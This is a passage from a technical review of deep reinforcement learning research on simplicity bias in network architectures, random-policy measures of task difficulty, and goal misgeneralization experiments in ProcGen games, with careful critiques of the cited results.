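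Fourier features have not become standard in leading agents. Gyenes and colleagues note that recent general-purpose robot models for point clouds still use plain coordinates. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which researchers often use as strong baselines, have no Fourier layer either. SimBa, a 2024 network design for actors and critics, instead strengthens the preference for simple functions.

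## Benchmark experiments with networks built to prefer simpler functions

Some researchers have improved agents by choosing network components that strengthen the preference for simple functions, rather than by helping the critic fit high frequencies. In image recognition and language modelling, larger networks usually perform better, but enlarging an ordinary network in deep reinforcement learning often makes the agent worse. *SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) argues that large networks succeed in other fields because their components bias them towards simple functions, and that agents need those components too.

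### SimBa and its simplicity score

A SimBa network first standardizes each observation variable, subtracting its running mean and dividing by its running standard deviation. This keeps variables with large values from dominating the others. A linear layer then turns the result into a vector $x$, which passes through one or more residual blocks:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x_l)).$$

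The MLP is a small ReLU network, and layer normalization rescales its input to a standard size. Each block adds its output to $x$, so the signal can also reach the end unchanged, and the blocks only have to learn corrections to a linear function. A final layer normalization fixes the size of the features before a linear layer turns them into a value or an action.

To measure how strongly an architecture favours simple functions, Lee and colleagues applied the average-frequency measure of Teney and colleagues to networks with random weights, two inputs and one output, using 90,000 points on a square grid. If $c(f)$ is the average frequency of a network $f$, the architecture's simplicity score is

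$$s = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{c(f)}\right],$$

where the expectation is an average over 100 sets of random weights. Lee and colleagues scored untrained networks because an agent's data keep changing, which makes trained networks hard to compare. They rely on earlier evidence that networks that start simple tend to end up simple.

Each input on the grid runs from −100 to 100, whereas Teney and colleagues used inputs between −1 and 1. The wider range probably makes the network look simpler than it would for standardized observations, most of which lie within a few units of zero. Layer normalization limits how much each block can add, so the linear path outweighs the blocks for inputs near 100. The grid also has only two dimensions, while the critic for a simulated dog has 261 inputs.

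### Performance as the networks grow

Lee and colleagues trained soft actor-critic agents on three humanoid tasks and widened the actor and critic together, from 0.1 to 17 million parameters in total. Agents with plain networks got worse as the networks grew, while agents with SimBa kept improving. When they enlarged the two networks separately, a larger critic generally helped and a larger actor tended to hurt. They suggest that the actor has a simpler function to learn, which agrees with Feng and Zhong's comparison of policies and value functions.

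SimBa's gains were largest on tasks with complicated bodies. It raised the average score from 136 to 706 on seven dog and humanoid tasks, where the maximum is 1,000, and from 679 to 823 on 20 easier tasks. SimBa also improved PPO in Craftax, an open-ended survival game, whereas sine layers had given PPO no consistent gain on control tasks.

SimBa agents also scored higher with more training on the same experience, and their scores kept rising up to 16 updates per step. They were trained without resets, which replace a network's weights with new random ones partway through training. BRO, another agent with a large critic, scored below 300 without resets at every update rate tested.

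*Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced SimBaV2, a successor to SimBa that controls the size of the weights as well as the features. Doubling the weights that feed a normalization layer leaves the layer's output unchanged but halves the gradient. Under plain gradient descent, each update then changes the weights by a quarter as much relative to their size. Learning can therefore slow as weights grow, and at different rates in different layers.

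SimBaV2 prevents this by rescaling the weights to length 1 after every update. It also rescales the features to length 1 and replaces the sum in each residual block with a learned weighted average. Its critic predicts a distribution over possible returns instead of a single number, and the agent rescales rewards to keep the targets in a fixed range.

On 57 control tasks, SimBaV2 reached an average normalized return of 0.848 with one update per step. The version of SimBa that used the most compute reached 0.818, and TD-MPC2 reached 0.749. The sizes of SimBaV2's weights, features and gradients stayed steady during training, while SimBa's fluctuated. Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to this stability. Their explanation doesn't depend on SimBaV2 learning simpler functions, although limiting its weights may also make its functions simpler. In Mavor-Parker and colleagues' experiments,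 growing weights pushed sine layers to high frequencies.

### Removing connections at random

Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that SimBa's performance fell once its networks grew beyond about 17 million parameters. They then removed a randomly chosen share of the connections before training and never restored them.

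Agents with 109 million parameters generally did better as the researchers removed more connections, up to 90 percent, the highest level tested. On tasks such as Humanoid-walk and Dog-run, returns were up to 40 percent higher than with the full network. At SimBa's default size of about 4.5 million parameters, removing a few connections helped slightly, but removing many hurt performance because too few weights remained.

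Sparsity raised the simplicity score by 0.3 to 0.4, while all of SimBa's components together raised it by 0.5, from 5.8 to 6.3. But sparse networks also had smaller weights overall than dense networks of the same size, and fewer dormant units, which hardly respond to any input. Updates from different experiences also interfered with one another less in the sparse networks.

Enlarging the full network reduced the effective rank of the critic's features, and sparsity raised it towards its maximum of 256. Both changes are the opposite of what a general preference for simplicity would suggest. The sparse critics, which were simpler by frequency before training, were more complex by effective rank afterwards.

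### Does simplicity cause the gains?

Lee and colleagues compared 12 architectures with about 4.5 million parameters each. The correlation between simplicity score and average return was 0.54 across all 12 and 0.79 among those that standardize observations. However, eight of the architectures were variants of SimBa that differed in their normalization and residual connections. These components also make large networks easier to train, so the correlation would probably appear even if simplicity had no effect.

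When Lee and colleagues removed observation normalization from SimBa, the simplicity score rose but the return fell considerably. They suggest that a uniform grid can't capture the benefit of standardizing real observations, which have uneven ranges. The grid's width may also explain the result. If the normalization layer adapts to the grid, it shrinks the inputs to between about −1.7 and 1.7, where the nonlinear blocks have more influence.

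Removing any of the other components lowered both the score and the return but hardly changed the usual indicators of plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning from new data. This is some evidence that simplicity matters, or at least that those indicators don't fully explain the lower return. But a component can also help optimization in ways that dormant units and feature sizes don't reveal.

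Resets are a stronger test because they leave the architecture, and hence its simplicity score, unchanged. Ma and colleagues found that resets greatly improved large full networks but did not help large sparse ones. At least part of the full networks' problem was therefore a loss of plasticity, which sparse networks largely avoid. These results don't rule out a role for simplicity after training, because giving a network new random weights also returns it to a simple function.

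*Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines several critic architectures with several training methods on Dog-run and Humanoid-run. Neither a better architecture nor a better training method was enough on its own for large critics. The most consistent method kept the number of connections constant but changed which connections existed as training progressed. A score computed before training can't reflect the benefits of such changes.

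### Penalizing complexity directly

A penalty on complexity tests the causal claim more directly than a new architecture does, because the network's components stay the same. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, developed one that works during training. They draw a straight line between two inputs from the data, evaluate the network at points along it, and fit a sum of Chebyshev polynomials $T_k$ to the outputs. The **effective degree** is

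$$\mathrm{ED} = \sum_k k\,|c_k|,$$

where $c_k$ is the fitted coefficient of $T_k$. For example, $0.5 + 0.3\,T_1 + 0.1\,T_3$ has an effective degree of $0.3 + 3 \times 0.1 = 0.6$, and a constant has an effective degree of 0. Averaging over many pairs of inputs gives a measure of complexity near the data, unlike SimBa's score, which uses an artificial grid.

Zhang and colleagues added this penalty to PPO agents on four ProcGen games. They trained the agents on 500 levels of each game and tested them on new levels, with three runs per game. The penalty raised final scores in Dodgeball, Fruitbot and StarPilot and sped up learning in Jumper. This is good evidence that directly constraining a policy's function can help the policy generalize, but it doesn't show that SimBa works the same way.

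Halving all the variation in the network's outputs halves the effective degree, even though the function keeps the same shape, so an actor can reduce this penalty by becoming less confident in its choices. Some of the benefit may come from this lower confidence. The version of the penalty used for the agents was also coarse, with four points per line and polynomials up to degree 3.

Zhang and colleagues penalized only the actor. They reasoned that penalizing the critic could hurt performance because a value function often needs sharp transitions, for instance at the edge of a cliff. The exact value functions of small problems make this concern reasonable, but they did not test it on ProcGen.

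Garbers (2026), in *Gauging, Measuring, and Controlling Critic Complexity in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, did penalize the critic, using a different measure. For a weight matrix with singular values $\sigma_i$, the spectral entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

Spectral entropy is high when the weight matrix uses many directions about equally and low when a few dominate. Garbers averages it over the critic's layers. It doesn't determine the frequency of the critic's function, because multiplying every weight by ten leaves the entropy unchanged but can make the critic's output far steeper.

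Garbers first examined 360 runs without a penalty. With TD3, an actor-critic algorithm that learns from stored experience, runs with lower entropy tended to have higher returns on Pendulum and HalfCheetah (rank correlations of −0.67 and −0.65). With PPO, the correlations were only 0.03 and −0.21. The runs also varied in learning rate, weight decay and the size of the initial weights, any of which could affect both entropy and return.

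The penalty reliably lowered the entropy of TD3's critics, but its effects on return depended on the task:

| Task (TD3) | Entropy without penalty | Entropy with strongest penalty | Return without penalty | Return with strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.23 | 1.76 | −1334 | −1334 |
| HalfCheetah | 2.81 | 2.74 | −789 | −738 |
| Walker2d | 2.82 | 2.57 | −7.1 | −10.8 |
| Ant | 2.95 | 2.90 | −2702.5 | −2702.0 |

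Garbers describes a large improvement on HalfCheetah, where a weaker penalty gave the best return, −712. But each average comes from only two runs, and the standard error without a penalty was 235. The returns are also all very low, as TD3 agents normally score in the thousands on HalfCheetah. The identical returns on Pendulum suggest that changing the critic did not affect how the agent acted. The experiment shows that the penalty controls spectral entropy, but it can't show whether a simpler critic helps an agent that has learned its task.

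Another way to constrain the critic is to limit the rank of the changes that training makes to its weights. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this improves returns and lowers the critic's training loss. A constraint that only prevented overfitting would normally raise the training loss, so easier optimization or better targets probably contributed to the gain.

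### When a simple function is the wrong one

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) varied the bias by changing only the activation function, which they represented as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to reduce the error on held-out data.

For image classification, ReLU was already close to the best choice. When the search started from ReLU, it found a function very similar to GELU, a smooth variant in common use, and accuracy hardly changed. The researchers then used the same images for regression, with the network outputting the class number as a single value. On photographs of house numbers, a learned activation function raised regression accuracy from 42.9 to 54.1 percent. Across the regression tasks, the more accurate networks computed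 more complex functions, as measured by how much the output rises and falls along lines between data points.

The best level of complexity varied across 16 tabular datasets. On modular addition, where the answer wraps around like the hours on a clock, a learned activation function reached high accuracy about ten times as fast as ReLU. The usual bias toward simpler functions therefore suits image classification but is too strong for some other problems.

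A preference for simpler functions can also lead a network to rely on the wrong feature. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, where either part was enough to predict the label. Accuracy was about 99.9 percent, but it fell to 48 percent when the digits were random, with or without their penalty, because the networks had ignored the vehicles. In a similar test, Teney and colleagues found that a network could be shifted towards using the photographs by learning an activation function for that purpose, although with enough training the network returned mainly to the digits.

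These experiments used fixed labels, so they apply to agents only by analogy. Most critics perform regression, while choosing between a few actions, as some actors do, is more like classification. This suggests that critics need more complex functions than actors do. SimBaV2's critic assigns probabilities to a fixed set of returns instead of using ordinary regression, which may explain part of its advantage.

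Changing the activation function would also be a good way to test SimBa. Researchers could keep its size, normalization and residual connections but replace ReLU with $\tanh(\alpha x)$, which tends to produce more complex functions as $\alpha$ increases. If returns fell as complexity rose, without problems in the gradients or weights, simplicity itself would be the likely cause of SimBa's gains.

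### Compatibility with the gains from Fourier features

SimBa and Fourier features both improve soft actor-critic agents, which seems contradictory if one makes functions simpler and the other makes them more complex. But the experiments measured complexity at different times and in different networks:

| Experiment | Where complexity was measured | Measure | Test of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
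| SimBa | Untrained network with two inputs | Average frequency | Return on the training task |
| Sparse SimBa | Untrained network; trained critic | Average frequency; effective rank | Return on the training task |
| Effective-degree penalty | Actor during training | Polynomial degree between observations | Return on new levels |
| Spectral-entropy penalty | Critic during training | Spread of singular values | Return on the training task |
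| Mavor-Parker and colleagues' sine layers | Trained critic's first layer | Cycles completed by each wave | Return with and without noisy observations |

At the settings that worked best, a sine layer would probably count as simple by SimBa's simplicity score. With Yang and colleagues' bandwidth of 0.001 and two inputs, a typical wave completes only about a twentieth of a cycle across the grid. Both designs therefore start with slowly varying functions. Training then greatly raises the sine layer's frequencies, and it may also add fine detail to a SimBa critic, especially a large one trained with many updates. SimBa's score doesn't show whether this happens, because it is measured only on untrained networks.

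Results on individual tasks suggest that the two methods partly solve different problems. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary agent's main problem seemed to be slow fitting on Walker-run and instability on Quadruped-run. SimBa raised the ordinary agent's score only from 629 to 687 on Walker-run, but from 117 to 884 on Quadruped-run. The two studies used different settings, but these results are consistent with SimBa mainly making training more stable. A critic that trains stably can still learn high frequencies where the value function contains them.

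## Untrained and random policies as a test of which tasks are easy

SimBa's simplicity score describes an untrained network without reference to any task. Running untrained networks as policies on a task is a more direct test of whether the task is easy. If many randomly drawn networks already do well, then good policies for the task are among the functions that random weights often produce, and less training is needed.

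### Ten thousand random networks per task

Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, ran this test on five classic control tasks. They drew each network's weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, ran the network for 20 episodes without training it, and recorded its average score. They used three architectures with tanh units and no bias terms: a linear network, a network with one hidden layer of four units, and a network with two such layers. They tested 10,000 networks of each architecture on each task.

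The table gives the best average score among the 10,000. The thresholds for a solved task come from public leaderboards.

| Task | Solved at | Linear | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 195 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Mountain Car, continuous force | 90 | 0 | 44.0 | 96.1 |
| Mountain Car | −110 | −120.2 | −137.7 | −123.3 |
| Acrobot | −60 | −75.6 | −77.3 | −76.0 |
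| Pendulum | −140 | −811.6 | −870.4 | −635.3 |

More than 3 percent of the linear networks solved CartPole, with only eight weights each, and Oller and colleagues call the benchmark trivial. On the continuous version of Mountain Car, where the agent also chooses how hard to push, only networks with two hidden layers succeeded, and fewer than 10 of the 10,000 did. No random network solved the other three tasks. (The paper's text lists Mountain Car among the tasks that simple networks can solve, but the best score misses the paper's own threshold.)

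The distribution of scores also helps show how easy a task is to learn. On CartPole, Acrobot and Pendulum, the networks' scores rise smoothly from worst to best, so an agent could plausibly improve in small steps. On Mountain Car, most networks never reach the top of the hill and get the same minimal score, so their scores don't show a learner which changes help.

A low share of good networks doesn't always mean that the task needs a complicated policy. In Mountain Car, a good rule is to push in the direction the car is already moving, and a linear network can represent that. But the car's speed never exceeds 0.07 in the units the network receives, so a network with weights of about 1 pushes only weakly. This is probably why linear networks failed on the continuous version. In the ordinary version, only the largest output counts, so a tiny difference between outputs is enough for a full push.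 Bias terms hurt performance in that version. Fewer than 0.1 percent of networks with biases ever reached the top, probably because a random bias of about 1 is much larger than the speed. Rescaling the observations would change these results without changing the task.

### From a share of networks to a waiting time

Suppose a share $p$ of random networks is good enough. The chance that $N$ draws include at least one of them is $1-(1-p)^N$, and the expected number of draws until the first is $1/p$. With $p = 0.03$, as for linear networks on CartPole, the expected number is about 33, and 100 draws include a good enough network 95 percent of the time. If none of 10,000 networks is good enough, $p$ is probably below 0.0003, which would make the expected number of draws more than 3,300.

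The share is tied to the parameter-function map. If $G$ is the set of policies that score well enough, then

$$p = \sum_{f \in G} P(f),$$

where $P(f)$ is the probability that random weights produce the policy $f$. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that $P(f)$ can be large only for simple functions. A reward function can therefore be easy because one good policy is very simple, or because a great many policies are good.

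The five-state corridor shows how $p$ changes when only the reward changes. Suppose a linear network receives the position $x = -1$, $0$ or $1$ for $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, and goes down if $wx+b$ is positive, with $w$ and $b$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. The best policy for the original reward is to go down everywhere. The network does this when $b > |w|$, which has probability 1/4.

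Now replace it with a shuttle reward. The agent gets 1 for each move down from $s_1$ or up from $s_2$, and 10 for reaching the bottom. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best policy is to shuttle between $s_1$ and $s_2$ forever, but to go down from $s_3$. That means down, up, down in order of position, and no linear network can switch twice. If slightly worse policies count as good, the picture changes:

| Score required, relative to the best policy | $p$ for the original reward | $p$ for the shuttle reward |
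|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/4 | 0 |
| 95% | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 90% | 1/4 | 3/8 |

The shuttle reward is impossible for this network at the strictest threshold, but it is the easier of the two rewards at the loosest. So $p$ depends on the reward function, the architecture and the threshold together. It also describes only the policy. An agent that learns through a critic may still struggle when $p$ is high, because the value function can be very complicated even when the reward and policy are simple.

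### Policy information capacity

Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, reduce the distribution of scores to a single number. If $R$ is the total reward in an episode and $\theta$ the random weights, the policy information capacity (PIC) is

$$\mathrm{PIC} = H(R) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[H(R \mid \theta)\right],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. PIC is high when different networks get different scores and each network's own score is consistent. If half of all networks always score 1 and the others always score 0, PIC is 1 bit. If every network scores 0 or 1 by luck, PIC is 0, because the choice of weights makes no difference. A variant called policy-optimal information capacity (POIC) replaces $R$ with a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability $e^{(R-R_{\max})/\eta}$, so that only scores near the maximum count for much.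 The temperature $\eta$ sets how near.

These two measures don't always rise as tasks get easier. If a share $p$ of networks always succeeds and the rest always fail, both measures equal the entropy of $p$, which is 0.19 bits at $p = 0.03$, 1 bit at $p = 0.5$, and 0.19 bits at $p = 0.97$. They measure how much an agent could learn by comparing networks, which is little when nearly all of them succeed. Similarly, *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that a problem gives a language model no learning signal if the model always solves it or never does.

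Furuta and colleagues tested both measures on 12 control tasks, using 56,000 random networks with 56 combinations of architecture and weight distribution. They compared the results with the average score of many trained agents on each task. POIC had a correlation of 0.81 with the trained scores, against 0.37 for the variance of the random networks' scores. With only 12 tasks, the true correlation for POIC could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. The random networks' average score, scaled to the range of their own scores, had a correlation of only 0.14 with the trained scores, so it is a poor guide to how well trained networks will do. This comparison didn't test the share of random networks that score well.

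### Acting greedily on a random policy's values

A random policy chooses among all actions with equal probability at every step, whereas a random network usually does the same thing each time it sees the same observation. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) asked whether the random policy's Q-function is enough to solve a task. This means calculating how much reward would follow each action if the agent acted randomly from then on, and always taking the action with the highest value.

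Choosing the action with the highest value under the random policy works in the corridor with its original reward. A randomly moving agent is more likely to reach the bottom from lower down, so going down has the higher value everywhere. With the shuttle reward, this method fails at $s_2$. An agent that moves at random seldom shuttles for long, so the values there are about 3.5 for up and 6.5 for down, and the greedy choice is down. An agent can correct this by recalculating each value on the assumption that the next action will be the best one. With the shuttle reward, it takes three rounds of recalculation before up has the higher value.

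Laidlaw and colleagues computed complete tables of states, actions and rewards for 155 deterministic environments, many of them shortened: 67 Atari games, 55 ProcGen levels and 33 grid worlds from MiniGrid. They then trained PPO on each for 5 million steps.

| Greedy choice on the random policy's values | PPO found a best policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Not always optimal | 15 | 36 |

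In two thirds of the environments, acting greedily on the random policy's values was optimal. PPO succeeded in 77 percent of those and 29 percent of the others. Predicting PPO's success from this property alone would be right 75 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always predicting success.

The effective horizon turns this into a graded measure. Consider an algorithm that tries every sequence of $k$ actions, follows each with $m$ episodes of random play, commits to the first action of the best sequence, and repeats. If there are $A$ actions, the effective horizon is

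$$H = k + \log_A m,$$

using the values of $k$ and $m$ that find a best policy most cheaply. With two actions, $k = 1$ and $m = 8$, it is 4. The algorithm needs $T^2A^H$ steps for episodes of length $T$, whereas the worst case for any algorithm grows as $A^T$. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. The worst-case formula gives about $10^{25}$ steps of experience, but PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

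Among environments that PPO solved, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual number of steps was 0.81, and for DQN it was 0.74. The correlation between the two algorithms' results was 0.77, so the effective horizon predicts each algorithm's results about as well as the other algorithm's results do. For both algorithms, a threshold on the prediction correctly classified 86 percent of environments as solved or unsolved.

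In a deterministic environment, an agent can succeed by memorizing a sequence of actions, without a network that generalizes. To rule this out, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, made the same environments repeat the previous action a quarter of the time. Acting greedily on the random policy's Q-function still achieved at least 95 percent of the best return in more than half of them. They also built an algorithm, SQIRL, that explores only by random play, fits the values with a neural network, and looks ahead a few steps. SQIRL solved 69 of the 155 environments, compared with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN. It solved 85 percent of those that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed on. Whatever their bias, ordinary networks can evidently fit the random policy's Q-function well enough for SQIRL to solve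 many benchmarks.

### Changing only the reward

Tasks differ in bodies, observations and dynamics as well as reward, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reward. A cleaner test keeps the environment fixed and changes only the reward.

Furuta and colleagues did this with 16 reward functions in each of two goal-reaching tasks. Most of the functions based the reward on some measure of distance to the goal, and the sparse ones gave a reward only near it. PIC and POIC were both positively correlated with PPO's scores.

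Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026), in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, found cases where the measures fail. They used three simulated robot arms that reach for a target, each with a dense reward, which penalizes distance at every step, and a sparse reward, which is −1 until the hand is within 5 centimetres. Soft actor-critic learned faster with the dense reward on every arm. With the sparse reward, it couldn't solve the two-joint arm at all without an extra technique that treats places the arm has reached as if they had been its targets. The measures, calculated from 10,000 random networks, were:

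| Arm | PIC, dense | PIC, sparse | POIC × 1,000, dense | POIC × 1,000, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One joint, 1 m | 4.01 | 0.085 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| One joint, 1.65 m | 4.15 | 0.071 | 4.11 | 1.20 |
| Two joints, 1.65 m | 4.20 | 0.046 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

POIC wrongly rates the sparse reward as easier than the dense reward for the two-joint arm. PIC rates dense rewards as easier than sparse ones for every arm, but it also rates the two-joint arm as the easiest of the three under dense rewards, although that arm was the hardest to train.

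PIC's problem may come partly from how researchers estimate it. Nkhumise and colleagues sort scores into 100,000 bins but run only 500 episodes per network. The estimated entropy of one network's scores can therefore be at most about 6.2 (the natural logarithm of 500), while the entropy of all networks' scores together can reach 11.5. As a result, a finely graded reward can produce a high PIC even when the weights have little effect on the score. The plain distributions of random scores did correctly rank dense rewards above sparse ones.

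The effective horizon has a mixed record on this test as well. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of their MiniGrid environments with extra rewards that act as hints without changing the best policy. The effective horizon's predicted changes in training time had a correlation of 0.48 with the actual changes for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. An older measure, based on how many steps ahead an agent must consider rewards, did worse for PPO (0.20) but better for DQN (0.70). The effective horizon's predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN, while predicting no change would have been off by factors of 1.3 and 1.9. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the predictions as accurate, which seems too generous. The effective horizon is much better at distinguishing between environments than at predicting how a new reward will affect training time in one of them.

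Theory gives one reason why the form of the reward matters. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) proved in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* that acting greedily on the values of a random policy is always optimal if the environment is deterministic, no two paths lead to the same state, and the only reward is an all-or-nothing one at the end. Under these conditions, an action has a positive value exactly when it can still lead to success, so a greedy agent stays on paths that can still succeed.

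When rewards are graded, the greedy choice based on a random policy's values can be wrong. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, give the example of a mountain race. The ridge leads to a fast finish worth 1 or, after a wrong turn, to a chasm worth 0, while the forest path always leads to a slow finish worth 3/4. Random play averages 1/2 on the ridge, so the greedy choice is the forest, even though an agent that avoided the wrong turn would get 1 on the ridge. If only the fast finish were rewarded, the forest would be worth 0 and the greedy choice would correctly be the ridge.

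A task can be hard even when the theorem holds. If only one sequence in a billion succeeds, random play needs about a billion attempts to find out which first action is better. He and colleagues used the idea to train language models on mathematics, where it raised single-attempt accuracy by 8.2 points over existing methods on three competition sets. They started from a pretrained model, which produces correct answers far more often than random text would.

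### Chosen tasks, trained weights and exploration

People choose benchmark tasks partly because agents can solve them. *Meta-World+* (2025) describes how the developers of a set of 50 robot-arm tasks rewrote its reward functions, with the stated aim of letting PPO solve every task within 20 million steps. Rewards like these also tend to describe something a person would want done. So the finding that random values suffice in two thirds of benchmark environments is weak evidence about reward functions in general. Karwowski and Douglas generated 140 small problems at random but trained no deep agents on them.

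The effective horizon also does not depend on what the agent sees. It is computed from the table of states and transitions, so it stays the same if one replaces a short list of coordinates with an image or with room numbers in random order. Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, trained DQN on many variants of four games, showing it either an image or a list of numbers. The effective horizon, two other measures computed from the table, and the type of game together explained about 60 percent of the variation in DQN's performance with lists of numbers and 30 percent with images. A single predictive model for both kinds of observation explained only 9 percent. Spectral bias acts on the map from observation to output, so these measures leave out its contribution to a task's difficulty.

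A trained network has different policies near its weights than a randomly initialized one does. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added small random changes to the weights of pretrained language models and counted how often this improved performance on a task. The share of changes that helped grew steadily with model size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, while untrained networks had hardly any good solutions nearby. Selecting the best models from several thousand changed copies and combining their answers by vote was competitive with reinforcement learning.

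Researchers disagree about what these improvements consist of. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) reports that adding a fixed random offset to the model's outputs, without changing its weights, recovers the same gains, so the models near the original need not be true specialists. The share also depends heavily on the behaviour. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tried 300 random changes at several noise levels and found improved versions for school mathematics in 12 of 18 models, but found none in any model for the three behaviours that tolerated the least change to the weights. Whichever account is right, a share measured at random initial weights can't be applied to an agent that starts from a pretrained network.

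Finally, a trained agent can score badly because it never found the reward, which is a real risk in the corridor with 99 inner states. Yet if the positions are scaled to run from −1 to 1, a quarter of random linear networks go straight down the corridor, however long it is. The policy is as simple as possible, and only the exploration is hard. Each random network follows one rule for a whole episode, while DQN and PPO explore mostly by varying single actions, so a task that random networks often solve can be nearly hopeless for DQN and PPO.

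## Trained agents offered a choice between two goals

An agent can score well and still have learned a different rule from the one its designers intended. Suppose a coin marks the rewarded end of the five-state corridor. The rules "go down" and "go to the coin" then earn the same reward, so the agent's score can't show which one it follows. Moving the coin to the top would reveal the rule, because the two rules would then send the agent in opposite directions.

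In several experiments, two goals earn the same reward, or nearly the same, during training. At test time, the researchers change the environment so that the goals require different behavior, and they record which one the agent pursues. Since the reward gave little or no reason to prefer either goal, something else in the training process must explain the choice.

### Wrong goals and lost skills

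*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first such experiments on deep agents. It distinguishes agents that fail a test because they have lost their capabilities, and so get stuck or wander, from agents that still move competently but head for the wrong place, which it calls **goal misgeneralization**. Both kinds of agent may have scored well on the reward function during training, because the failure appears only in situations that training left out.

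They also give a formal version of this distinction. For a path $\tau$ that the agent takes at test time, they compare two probabilities:

$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The first averages over agents that each pursue some reward function $R$, and the second over arbitrary fixed policies $d$, with prior weights $\eta$. If the agent earns little reward but $p_{\mathrm{agt}}$ is larger on average than the second, the agent is pursuing some other goal. In a small grid world, this calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent walking to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for an agent that got lost. The sums are intractable for larger environments, so in the video games Langosco and colleagues judged the goal from the agent's behaviour.

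They expected agents to adopt proxies that correlate with the intended goal during training but are easier to learn. A proxy might be easier to learn because its features are "simpler or more favored by the inductive biases of the model", or because it is denser, meaning the agent achieves it more often.

### Coins, corners, gems and keys

The main experiments used PPO agents on modified ProcGen games. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The coin still had a slight influence, since agents missed it somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one. When the coin was placed at random in 2 percent of the training levels,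 agents missed it far less often, and more randomness helped further.

Agents in a maze behaved similarly. After training with cheese in the upper right corner, they went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training, so going to the corner no longer always worked. Agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

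In a second maze, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in random positions, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent favoured colour over shape, going to the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the line to get there.

In the last game, the agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest it opens uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the keys shown in its inventory display. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to collect keys partly because keys are a less sparse goal than chests. The training levels also never gave the agent a reason to stop collecting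 keys, so a preference for simple functions isn't needed to explain the result.

In the CoinRun agents, the actor apparently learned to "go right" and the critic to "be next to the wall". On 950 images, the critic's value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times and walked through every time, although the critic gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. This difference between the networks fits the one in the corridor, where the policy can be constant but the value has to change with distance. However, neither network had trained on positions beyond the wall, so both were extrapolating.

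### Colour channels and random seeds

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the test with the gem. The game shrinks each image to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time, so an agent might choose the gem because it could not see the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew both objects in pure colours and used a small maze without dead ends, which cut training from 40 GPU hours to 40 minutes. The first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

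They then trained more than 1,000 agents. The first 100 differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and the training levels. A trained agent reached an object in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for random movement. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20 percent of the time, so they counted a share of 80 percent as a full preference.

Most of these agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, and several had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line and others the gem. Changing only the seed could therefore reverse an agent's choice between colour and shape.

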